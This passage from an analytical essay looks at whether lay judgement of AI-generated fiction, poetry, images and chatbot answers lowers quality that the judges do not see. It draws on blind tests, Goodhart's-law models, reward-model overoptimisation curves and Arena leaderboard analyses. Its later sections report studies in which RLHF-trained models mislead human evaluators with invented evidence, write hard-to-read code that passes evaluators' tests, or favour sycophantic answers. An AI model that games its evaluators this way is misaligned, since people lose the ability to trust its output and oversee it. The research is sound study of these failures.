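Another experiment, *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026), tested whether lay readers fail to notice a quality or notice it and like it. It used ten of the winning stories from a fiction competition, each about 500 words long. GPT-4o reduced each story to a one-sentence premise, then wrote a new story from that premise alone. One of the human stories follows Tom, who drinks in secret on a park bench. He remembers screaming his daughter's name in a playground while other parents hurried their children away, and he still does not know where she is. In GPT-4o's version, a man called Sam sits in a dark room with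 a whiskey bottle in one hand and his dead daughter's stuffed lion in the other. By the end he resolves to honour her memory by trying to change.

In a pilot study, readers split almost evenly over which story in each pair was kitschier, but they meant different things by the word. In the main study, the researchers therefore offered four definitions and asked each of 101 participants to choose one to apply. Among those who took kitsch to mean emotionally manipulative or sentimental writing, 85 per cent of votes named the AI's story as the kitschier. The figure was 71 per cent among those who took it to mean writing that is very easy to absorb. The participants did not know that AI had written any of the stories.

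Readers still enjoyed the AI's stories more in 67 per cent of comparisons. Among those who defined kitsch as ease of reading, the rate of enjoying the AI's story more rose from 52 to 80 per cent when they called it kitschier. Only readers who used "kitsch" to mean bad art enjoyed stories less when they called them kitschy. Many readers saw the sentimentality when asked, and either did not mind it or liked it.

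That result weakens the version of the first premise in which lay readers don't notice what experts notice, and supports the version in which they notice it but weigh it differently. It also bears on the idea of testing whether lay readers change their minds when someone points out a fault. Readers given a definition of sentimentality could pick it out, and they still enjoyed what they read. But nobody had told them that sentimentality was a fault, or taught them what the human story did instead. The experiment also had no expert readers except the competition's judges, who had seen only the human entries.

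### Recognising who made a work

Many widely reported experiments on AI art test only whether people can tell who made a work. Porter and Machery's (2024) poetry experiment is useful because it measured judgements of both quality and origin. Participants read ten poems and rated each on 14 qualities. Five were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson, T. S. Eliot and Dorothea Lasky, and ChatGPT 3.5 had written the other five in the styles of other poets. One group of 230 people, who knew nothing about the authors, then guessed whether a person or an AI had written each poem.

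*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalyses the data and reports that this group identified the source correctly 47.3 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. They judged 61 per cent of the AI poems to be human work, compared with 55 per cent of the human poems. They rated the quality of the AI poems at 5.30 out of 7 on average, and the human poems at 4.18. According to Klinge and colleagues, Porter and Machery's explanation is that readers found the AI poems more straightforward and accessible. One AI poem in the style of Lord Byron gives a woman "eyes that shine like stars above". The comparison puts the human poets at a disadvantage, since Chaucer's English can be hard to understand for reasons unrelated to the quality of his verse. The experiment also had no expert panel, so it shows which poems lay readers like but not what they miss.

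Chen and colleagues compared each reader's verdicts on different poems, allowing for how human each poem seemed to readers overall. When a reader rated a poem one point higher for quality, the chance that they called it human was 11.5 percentage points higher. The link was just as strong for AI poems as for human ones. People seem to treat their own enjoyment as evidence of a human author, although for these ten poems that evidence was misleading.

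In 2024 Scott Alexander posted 50 images on Astral Codex Ten, 26 of them AI-generated, and 11,123 readers tried to tell which were which. The median score was 60 per cent. Chen and colleagues found that readers were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite, after allowing for the picture's general appearance and the reader's general habits. This held for all 50 pictures. AI images made up 52 per cent of the test and about 56 per cent of favourites. Even among readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI picture as their favourite, and four in five of those believed a person had made it.

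Training helped somewhat. Respondents who described art as their job or greatest passion got 66.9 per cent right, compared with 59.0 per cent for those who knew almost nothing about it. Alexander had removed images with obvious defects, such as malformed hands, which made the test harder than recognising AI images online, and readers of one blog are not a representative sample of the public. The score measures how well people could tell AI pictures from human ones. Each person also chose a favourite picture, which gives some evidence of what they liked but doesn't show how experts and lay viewers would rank the same pictures for quality. The evidence of a gap between the two groups is therefore much weaker for pictures than for prose.

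The evidence is weaker again for music. Chen and colleagues describe a listening test by Shank and colleagues in which two groups of nearly 150 people heard short excerpts, all composed by people. Listeners said whether they thought each excerpt was by a person or an AI, then rated how much they liked it. They gave lower ratings to the excerpts they attributed to AI. The test shows that suspicion of AI goes with lower enjoyment, but it cannot show whether listeners miss faults in generated music, because none of the excerpts were generated.

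Software has become very good at recognising AI text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports a test on 36,000 documents, in which a version of Google's Gemini 4 given only a simple prompt detected 97 per cent of the fully AI-generated texts. Two of the leading models also identified whether a text came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google with 98 per cent accuracy. Generated prose evidently has many regularities that most people do not notice, but these are not necessarily faults. A program that can identify which company's model wrote a text may still be poor at judging whether the text is worth reading.

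### Where taste matters less

Disagreements over translation are harder to put down to taste than disagreements over fiction and poetry, because a translation has to mean what the original means. In 2021 Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google asked professional translators to mark the errors in translations from a competition between machine translation systems, with the whole document in view. Crowd workers had already rated the same systems. The professionals ranked them in a substantially different order and, unlike the crowd workers, clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. In this case the lay raters had missed errors, so the disagreement was not just a matter of taste.

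Summaries of articles give a similar result. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowd workers' ratings with experts' on coherence, relevance, fluency and consistency (whether a summary sticks to the facts of its source). The crowd hardly distinguished between these criteria. Its most common score was 4 out of 5 on every criterion, whereas the experts' most common score varied. On consistency, the crowd agreed with the experts less than would be expected by chance, scoring −0.35 on a chance-corrected measure of agreement.

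The experts gave most summaries high marks for consistency, while the crowd spread its marks more widely, so some of the disagreement is about how to use the scale. The negative number therefore does not necessarily mean that the crowd preferred inaccurate summaries. Its failure looks more like inattention or misunderstanding of the question. That is still a problem for anyone who relies on the ratings, but better instructions or pay might fix it. They would be less likely to help if the raters actually preferred inaccurate summaries.

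AI judges matched the experts more closely than the crowd did on most criteria. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, reached 0.65 for consistency, but on fluency it disagreed with the experts almost as much as the crowd did (−0.38 against −0.39). AI judges did much worse in the slop study by Shaib and colleagues, so whether a model can stand in for an expert seems to depend a good deal on how specific the question is.

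These cases, together with the style comparisons in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, are the strongest support for the first premise. Lay raters disagreed with experts on questions such as whether a sentence means the same as the original, or whether a passage resembles the writing it imitates, and a difference in taste doesn't easily explain that. For overall literary quality, the evidence fits the view that lay raters weigh qualities differently from experts at least as well as the view that they fail to see them.

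### What an "AI" label does

Buyers often have a belief about who made a work, which blind tests remove. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) measured how much that belief matters, using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways. They took 30 of the versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own from short instructions. 556 people chose which of two passages better matched a given style, such as Cockney or science fiction.

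People chose GPT-4's passage over Queneau's 55.3 per cent of the time when neither was labelled. This fell to 47.8 per cent with correct labels and rose to 61.5 per cent when the labels were swapped. The passages were identical throughout, so the labels alone accounted for the difference of almost 14 percentage points. Thirteen AI models given the same task were swayed far more, by 34 points. Replacing lay judges with AI models would therefore not remove this bias unless the developer also hid who wrote each passage.

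In Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, authorship labels had a large effect on ratings, but readers' preference for the AI poems was somewhat larger. Chen and colleagues calculate that people who thought the poems were by named poets rated them 0.81 points higher, on the seven-point scale, than people who thought they were by an AI program. People who knew nothing about the authors rated the AI poems 1.12 points higher than the human poets' poems.

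Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University studied how 1,682 adults reacted to short stories from a set of six, three by people and three by ChatGPT, and sometimes gave them false information about the author. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, readers rated a story more favourably if they believed a person had written it, yet on average they rated ChatGPT's stories higher. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) puts ChatGPT's lead at 6 per cent for quality and 8 per cent for how engaging the stories were.

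The penalty for labelling writing as AI-generated is also hard to reduce. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments, with 27,491 participants, that looked for ways to reduce it. Justin Berg, a co-author of what appears to be the same research, says in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* that the team tried changing a story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but none of these reliably helped.

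Readers who mark down a story because it is labelled as AI-generated are not necessarily making a mistake, since some of them want human authorship for its own sake. But without a label, people tend to credit the works they like best to humans, so a generated picture or poem they like may not be marked down at all.

A lower rating does not always mean a lost sale. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people the beginning of a short story, told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had, and offered everyone the chance to pay or work for the rest. Those who believed an AI had written it rated it lower, but they spent as long reading it as the others did and were willing to pay just as much to find out how it ended.

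## Why selection by a weak judge can lower the quality it cannot see

Experts and general readers can disagree about a passage without affecting what gets written next. The third premise therefore requires a mechanism by which readers' choices suppress the qualities they overlook. Simple models of selection show when this happens, and that a judge's failure to notice a quality is not enough to cause it.

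### Two gaps

Tuning a model on human ratings can go wrong in two ways. The reward model may predict the raters badly, so the tuned model learns to produce work that scores well but that the raters would dislike. Or the reward model may predict the raters perfectly, but the raters may miss something that affects quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) drew this distinction in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and said that their experiments covered only the first problem.

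*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of that mismatch from image generation. The researchers trained an image generator only to raise its score from CLIP, a program that measures how well a picture matches a caption. After 400 steps the CLIP score rose 7.3 per cent, but the scores from two programs that predict people's preferences fell by 2.8 and 4.4 per cent. CLIP is a poor guide to taste, correctly predicting which picture people preferred only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the best of the four programs they tested. Ordinary viewers would probably have noticed the pictures getting worse, so collecting more of their ratings or training a better reward model would have helped.

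Neither remedy closes the gap between lay judgement and hidden quality. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, isolate this gap by assuming a reward model fitted to unlimited ratings. If raters lean towards answers that endorse a user's mistaken belief, even this ideal model will score those answers higher. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that real raters do lean this way and also favour longer answers. In such cases the evaluator approves of the result, and the system has been optimised past its evaluator in the sense the third premise requires, whereas in the CLIP case the developers had only stopped tracking what the evaluator wanted.

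### How judgement reaches the product

People's choices affect generative media through several channels, and only some of them alter the model.

| Channel | What people do | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training ratings | Raters compare outputs, and a reward model learns from their choices | The model's weights, and so everything it later produces |
| Public votes | Visitors to a website choose between the outputs of rival models | Which models developers release and promote, and the weights if a developer trains on the votes |
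| Engagement tests | Users receive different versions of a product, and the company records how much they use each | Which version everyone gets, and the weights if the records go into training |
| Sales | Buyers choose books, songs and pictures | Which works stay visible and what sellers make next, but the weights only if a later model trains on the successful works |

Sellers also select before the public sees anything, by generating many versions and keeping one. This kind of selection is the easiest to analyse and a reasonable stand-in for training. Gao and colleagues compared picking the best of many outputs with retraining the model. They found that, for a given rise in the reward model's score, both methods changed the score that the reward model was meant to predict by broadly similar amounts.

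### Picking one opening from a hundred

Suppose a self-publisher generates n openings for a novel and keeps the one a lay judge likes best. Each opening has a visible appeal, a, which is all the judge responds to, and a hidden quality, h. Both follow the standard normal distribution, so each averages 0 and about two-thirds of openings score between −1 and 1 on it. The correlation between a and h is r, and when r is negative, more appealing openings tend to have less hidden quality.

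The most appealing of 10 openings has an expected appeal of 1.54, and the most appealing of 100 has 2.51. Openings with appeal a have an average hidden quality of r × a, so the winner's expected hidden quality is r times its expected appeal.

| Openings generated | Expected appeal of the winner | Hidden quality if r = 0.5 | Hidden quality if r = 0 | Hidden quality if r = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
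| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0 | −1.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0 | −1.93 |

When r is 0, the judge in effect picks hidden quality at random, so it stays at the average however many openings the seller generates. For hidden quality to decline, the judge must be blind to it and whatever makes an opening appealing must also tend to make it worse in other ways. With r at −0.5 and 100 openings, the winner has below-average hidden quality about 92 per cent of the time.

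A fall in hidden quality does not necessarily make the work worse overall, even by an expert's standard. If an expert values an opening at a + w·h, where w is the weight she gives to hidden quality, the winner's expected value is (1 + w·r) times its expected appeal. This is below the average opening's value only when w·r is less than −1. With r at −0.5, she would have to care more than twice as much about hidden quality as about appeal. The editor imagined earlier gave vivid imagery 30 per cent of the weight and economy 70, so if imagery is the visible appeal and economy the hidden quality, her w is about 2.3. She would rate the winner slightly below an average opening if r were −0.5 and slightly above one if r were −0.4, although its economy would still have fallen in the second case.

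The blind tests suggested that lay readers often notice a quality but give it too little weight, which does less damage than missing it altogether. The lay reader in the same example gave economy 20 per cent of the weight, a quarter as much as imagery. If he picks from 100 openings with r at −0.5, the winner's economy averages about −0.70, compared with −1.25 if he ignores economy. If he gave economy half as much weight as imagery, it would not fall.

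Careless judging also limits the damage. Suppose the judge responds only to appeal but perceives it with a random error that varies as much as appeal does. The best of 100 openings then has an expected appeal of only 1.77 and an expected hidden quality of −0.89. When appeal and hidden quality conflict, a developer who makes lay ratings more consistent also increases the loss of hidden quality.

Real outputs may not follow a normal distribution, but Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't require one. Let U be the share of a model's outputs that score no higher than a given output. Picking the highest-scoring of N outputs changes the average level of any trait by N times the covariance between the trait and U^(N−1). With two openings and normal distributions, this gives 0.56r, the same as the simpler calculation. As N grows, U^(N−1) is close to zero for all but the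 highest-scoring outputs, so the direction of change depends increasingly on the traits of those few. A trait that is uncommon among high-scoring outputs in general may be common among the very highest-scoring ones, so the effects of mild selection can be a poor guide to the effects of strong selection.

The researchers tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of N fresh answers, endorsement became more common on those questions as N grew, and less common on the rest. The reward models were ordinary ones trained on limited data, so the bias did not necessarily come from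 the raters. The experiment still supports the claim that the same selection pressure can raise or lower a trait, depending on how the trait correlates with the score.

The channel matters most when selection happens repeatedly. If nobody alters the model, the seller's next hundred openings come from the same distribution, and the next winner's hidden quality again averages −1.25. If a developer instead retrains the model after each round so that its typical opening resembles the last winner, without changing the spread of its output or the correlation, the next winner's hidden quality averages −2.51, and that of the one after averages −3.76. Neither the spread nor the correlation would stay the same for long, but the losses can accumulate, which they cannot do when buyers only choose among finished works. Sellers who instruct a model to imitate last month's bestseller can have a similar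 effect without changing its weights. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this evolutionary selection, because each round's survivors shape the candidates in the next.

### Why appeal and hidden quality might compete

The correlation belongs to the set of works on offer, and it depends on why they differ from one another. Suppose a work's appeal is its maker's skill plus an emphasis on pleasing at first sight, and its hidden quality is skill minus that emphasis. If skill and emphasis vary independently, then

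r = (variance of skill − variance of emphasis) / (variance of skill + variance of emphasis).

If skill varies three times as much as emphasis, r is 0.5, and if the reverse is true, r is −0.5. A hundred openings from one model and one set of instructions probably differ little in skill, so they may vary mostly in emphasis. Different models, and successive versions of the same model, also differ in skill. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning made both experts and general readers like the AI's passages more. This looks like a gain in skill and is evidence that r can be positive. Lay selection could therefore favour both better models and the showier drafts from each.

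Some qualities that a weak judge cannot see inherently conflict with appeal. For example, no version of Kant's story could have both the restraint that the expert admired in the human version and the generated version's string of similes. Other qualities compete with appeal only because both need something scarce, such as words on the page, working time or capacity in the model.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but miss curiosity and creative thinking. If a teacher has limited attention, a bonus for test scores shifts that attention away from what the tests don't measure.

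In their model, a teacher chooses how much effort to put into each kind of teaching, and the school can reward only the kind it can measure. Leaving aside the risk that luck in the scores creates for the teacher, the best bonus for each unit of measured effort is

V₁ − s × V₂,

where V₁ is the value of one more unit of measured effort, V₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured effort, and s is the amount of unmeasured effort the teacher drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If V₁ is 1, V₂ is 2 and s is 0.5, the best bonus is zero. The condition for rewarding measured effort to do more harm than good, that s × V₂ exceeds V₁, has the same form as the condition for the total value of the chosen opening to fall.

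But s can also be negative. If preparing a good grammar lesson makes it easier to teach pupils to write well, the teacher puts more effort into both, and the best bonus is larger than if the two were unrelated. With s at −0.5 in the same example, the best bonus rises from 0 to 2. Likewise, rewarding visible appeal can hurt hidden quality if the two compete for resources, but need not if they share skills.

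The paper also explains why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can measure lateness but not courtesy or attention to detail, which a builder chasing the bonus would neglect. A fixed fee works better, provided the builder will do some careful work without extra pay. A language model's closest equivalent to this care is probably what it learned by imitating human writing before anyone rated its output, and strong preference training can override that.

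Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same economics to AI. They consider a system that divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, only some of which are evaluated. They prove that the system puts too little effort into the unevaluated qualities, and conclude that this follows from the limits of evaluation itself, so developers cannot simply patch it.

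"Too little" here means less than under an ideal division of effort, not less than in the past. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, and the level of each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation covers only one of them and determines 80 per cent of the system's priorities, with the true aim determining the rest, the other quality gets about 4 per cent of the effort instead of the ideal 50. Yet a system with 13 times the budget, divided the same way, would raise that quality to the level that an ideal division of the original budget would have produced. If AI systems become more capable fast enough, hidden quality can improve every year while falling further behind what was possible.

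Wang and Huang's main proof also assumes that effort on one quality never improves another, so it does not cover the case where grammar lessons help with writing. The proof therefore shows what happens when qualities compete for effort, but it does not show that they compete in generated novels or songs.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Space and attention on the site are limited, so the squares of the four levels cannot add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

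Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system moves resources into the first two, all four may reach 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible. If it continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement quality end at about 7.1 each and the total falls to 14.1. The early trades raise the total because the two measured attributes started so low. The later trades lower it even though the measured score keeps rising, so early success is weak evidence that it is safe to continue.

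Whether the system ends up worse than it started depends partly on how bad the neglected attributes can get. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee an overall loss only if at least one neglected attribute can fall far enough. For a popular novel there may be a limit, since lay readers will presumably notice incoherent prose or a plot that contradicts itself, but there is no such limit for a translated contract that the client cannot read.

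The paper considers two remedies. The designers could stop the system from changing attributes that its instructions leave out, or they could regularly revise the instructions to cover whatever currently matters most. Both require someone who can tell what is happening to diversity and well-being. To correct flattering answers, Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreeing with a mistaken user, which also requires a reliable way to detect such agreement.

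### Kinds of Goodhart effect

The recommendation system improved before it got worse, which cannot happen in the example of the openings. With r fixed, stronger selection either keeps raising the total value or lowers it from the start. The total can rise and then fall only if stronger selection comes with a change in the relationship between what the judge rewards and what people want. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways optimising a proxy can break its connection with the goal, and only some of these can make results improve and then get worse.

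Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind and is unavoidable with any imperfect proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better players than average, but not as good as their height suggests. If a proxy equals the goal plus independent random error, and the goal and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, then the goal still rises with the proxy, but on average only half as much. A publisher who picks manuscripts by a test audience's scores will be disappointed in the winners, but will still get better books than by picking at random.

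Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes works into a range where the old relationship between the judge's score and quality no longer holds. Among ordinary answers to a question, longer ones may be more informative, and a reward model may learn to favour length. Optimising for its score then produces answers so long that the extra words only waste the reader's time. Likewise, one striking simile on a page may be a sign of a good writer, but a simile in every sentence is exhausting. *Embedded Agency* points out that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

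In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy without changing what used to produce it, as the Kenyan pupils did when they memorised lists of impressive words. A model trained on raters' preferences may similarly learn the surface features of admired prose without the observation that gave those features a purpose.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant recall a possibly apocryphal story that British officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A seller who pays for fake reviews manipulates a bookshop's ranking in a similar way. Gao and colleagues doubted that the models they tested in 2022 were powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their results might not apply to models that were.

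El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish weak Goodhart, where a proxy stops being useful, from strong Goodhart, where it becomes harmful. They show that which one occurs depends largely on how common very large errors are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, consider a goal and an error that are both normally distributed and may be correlated. The goal keeps rising with the proxy as long as the goal varies more than the error. The openings lost total value only when this condition failed, because the expert cared so much about hidden quality that the judge's error varied more than the total value.

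The result changes if enormous judging errors are much more common than exceptionally good works. A very high score is then far more likely to come from an extreme error than from an excellent work. When such errors are independent of quality, further selection stops helping. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which the largest errors tend to occur on the worst works, and there selection drives quality down to its minimum. They built it to show that such a collapse is possible, not to describe a known market. For media, it would mean that the works lay audiences overrate most are among the worst. A few huge hits can dominate sales without this being true, because success also depends on publicity and on people wanting what others have.

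### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how improvement turns into decline when a model is optimised too far. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and called its scores the gold scores. They used most of its 100,000 comparisons between outputs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the gold scores as they went.

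They described the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. For picking the best of n outputs, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. This makes d about 1.2 for 10 outputs and 1.9 for 100. The gold scores fitted two curves:

- best of n: d × (α − β × d)
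- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects the initial gains and β reflects how quickly they erode, and both differ between the two methods. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the first curve would peak at a d of 2, when the user picks from about 150 outputs. The gold score would return to its starting level at a d of 4, which would take about 24 million outputs. Picking outputs therefore does serious damage only slowly, while reinforcement learning can go further because each step starts from the model that the last step produced and the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

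Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 outputs, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more. Regressional effects cannot produce a decline under the usual assumptions about random error, so they attributed the decline mainly to extremal effects, as the outputs became unlike anything in the proxy's training data.

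These curves describe the gap between a reward model and the judge it imitates. The gold score stood in for the human raters' judgment, so the raters would have been able to see the decline when that score fell. The curves are therefore only an analogy for what happens to qualities that raters miss. A small reward model standing in for a large one is a little like a lay reader standing in for an expert, but the small models were trained on the large one's judgments, and lay readers have mostly not learned from MFA graduates. Lay readers' approval could have a much weaker connection with hidden quality from the start, and the experiment doesn't show where that quality would peak, or whether it would peak at all.

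Some newer training methods adjust the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods overoptimise too, and that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits them well when GPT-4's verdicts serve as the gold standard. Correcting the training for its bias towards long answers did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

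*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) worked out how the gains depend on the amount of preference data, which the 2022 experiments had left unclear. The study used a gold reward model with 70 billion weights, proxies with up to 4 billion, and as many as 300,000 comparisons. The gold score improved roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Developers can therefore avoid most of the decline by limiting how far the model moves to what their data can support. But extra data helps very slowly. Under this law, doubling the improvement that 1,000 comparisons can support would take around a trillion comparisons. The study also found that optimising against a reward model behaves much like choosing among independent, normally distributed options with noisy information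 about which is better. This is close to the example of the seller and the openings.

Developers can also collect ratings of new outputs during training and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k such rounds should raise the final gold score by β × d × log k, if the curve keeps its shape. According to *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), later work found that repeated rounds do reduce overoptimisation, with diminishing gains. The new ratings help by making the reward model better at predicting what people think of the new outputs. If they come from the same lay judges, they add no information about the qualities those judges overlook, and training against the more accurate reward model will then satisfy the judges' preferences more effectively, including the mistaken ones.

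## Experiments and leaderboards that optimised for lay approval

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people, so their curves cannot show what happens to human judgement when a developer optimises for it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by training language models on signals of human approval, then asking people to check the models' output on tasks where the researchers knew the right answers.

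### Wrong answers that people approve

In the reading comprehension task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other task, a second model wrote a short Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average. Both models were small, with 7 billion weights, and had first learned to imitate human arguments or programs.

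The researchers ran the reading task with two reward models. One predicted how people had judged arguments about similar questions, and the other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. The team had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so it watched how people checked programs. Evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

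For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computing or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. None knew whether an output came from before or after the training, and they were paid more for correct judgments.

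| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

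Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly improved. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of problems does not explain the increase. With the first reward, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the retrained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazier. The outputs had changed. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, they were more consistent, and the made-up evidence in them was more convincing. One argument supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic figures, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

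As approval rose, the incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who could not follow a program had to rely on their own tests, which it often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones. The earlier model's incorrect program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test. Programmers value readable code even when it is wrong, because they can find and fix the mistake.

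In a control run, the researchers rewarded the models only for true correctness. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators' mistaken approvals increased much less than in the main experiment. The reading model's arguments were often unconvincing even when its answers were right, so evaluators chose "unsure". On programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence became a better guide to whether a program worked. The main result therefore depended on what was rewarded, not on reinforcement learning alone.

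This experiment shows a gap between human approval and hidden quality. Real people approved of more wrong answers, so the models had not only exploited flaws in the reward. The evaluators were not lay judges in the usual sense, since those checking programs could program. Their weakness came partly from the time limit, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether more time or more skilled evaluators would change the results. The experiment supports only the milder form of the third premise, because correctness mostly failed to improve rather than getting much worse.

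The paper's list of training inputs for the reading task includes the question and the two answers but not the passage. If that list is complete, the model was generating arguments about a passage it had never received, so it had little chance of becoming more accurate and could easily have earned a higher reward by inventing evidence. The programming model did receive the full problem, so its results are stronger evidence.

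### Public votes on chatbots

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, opened in 2023 and became the best-known ranking of chatbots. A visitor types a request, reads two anonymous answers and votes for one of them or for a tie. Because some models face stronger opponents than others, the site fits a score to each model instead of ranking them by how often they win. It uses the same formula as a reward model, so the difference between two scores predicts how the votes will split. On the conventional scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

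The operators noticed that some small models ranked surprisingly high. To find out how much presentation contributed, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula. In a simplified version that includes only length, the predicted chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g × z)),

where a and b are the models' scores, z is the difference in length divided by the combined length, and g measures how much voters favour longer answers. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, z is only 0.02, but for answers of 40 and 20 tokens it is 0.33. If g were 1 and the models were otherwise equal, an answer twice as long as its rival would win about 58 per cent of the time. The full version also counts headings, bold text and lists.

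Length mattered much more than the other features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, small models from OpenAI and xAI, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model rose considerably, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on difficult requests.

Voters therefore consistently favour certain kinds of presentation, though it is less clear that this is a mistake. Li and colleagues point out that an answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning, in which case the correction removes some real quality along with the padding. They suggest randomised trials to separate the two. The analysis included no check on whether the winning answers were correct, so it shows what lay judges reward but does not measure hidden quality.

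Surge AI reports examining 500 Arena votes and disagreeing with 52 per cent of them. In one of its examples, the voter preferred an answer stating that a 9-inch round cake tin is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. But Surge AI sells expert labelling to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in discrediting free public votes. It also does not explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them or whether the reviewers knew which answer had won.

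If each vote had a clear winner, someone voting at random would disagree with the reviewers about half the time. Taken at face value, a 52 per cent disagreement rate would therefore mean that the votes had almost nothing to do with accuracy as the reviewers saw it, rather than that voters strongly preferred errors. But if most votes are nearly random, even a slight shared preference for long answers can decide the ranking once the site has collected thousands of votes.

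### Llama 4 and private testing

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report, says users were puzzled because they did not find Maverick better than lower-ranked models. It cites TechCrunch's explanation that the leaderboard version was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the one available to users. According to Surge AI, a request for the time produced a long reply that used bullet points, bold text and emojis but did not answer the question.

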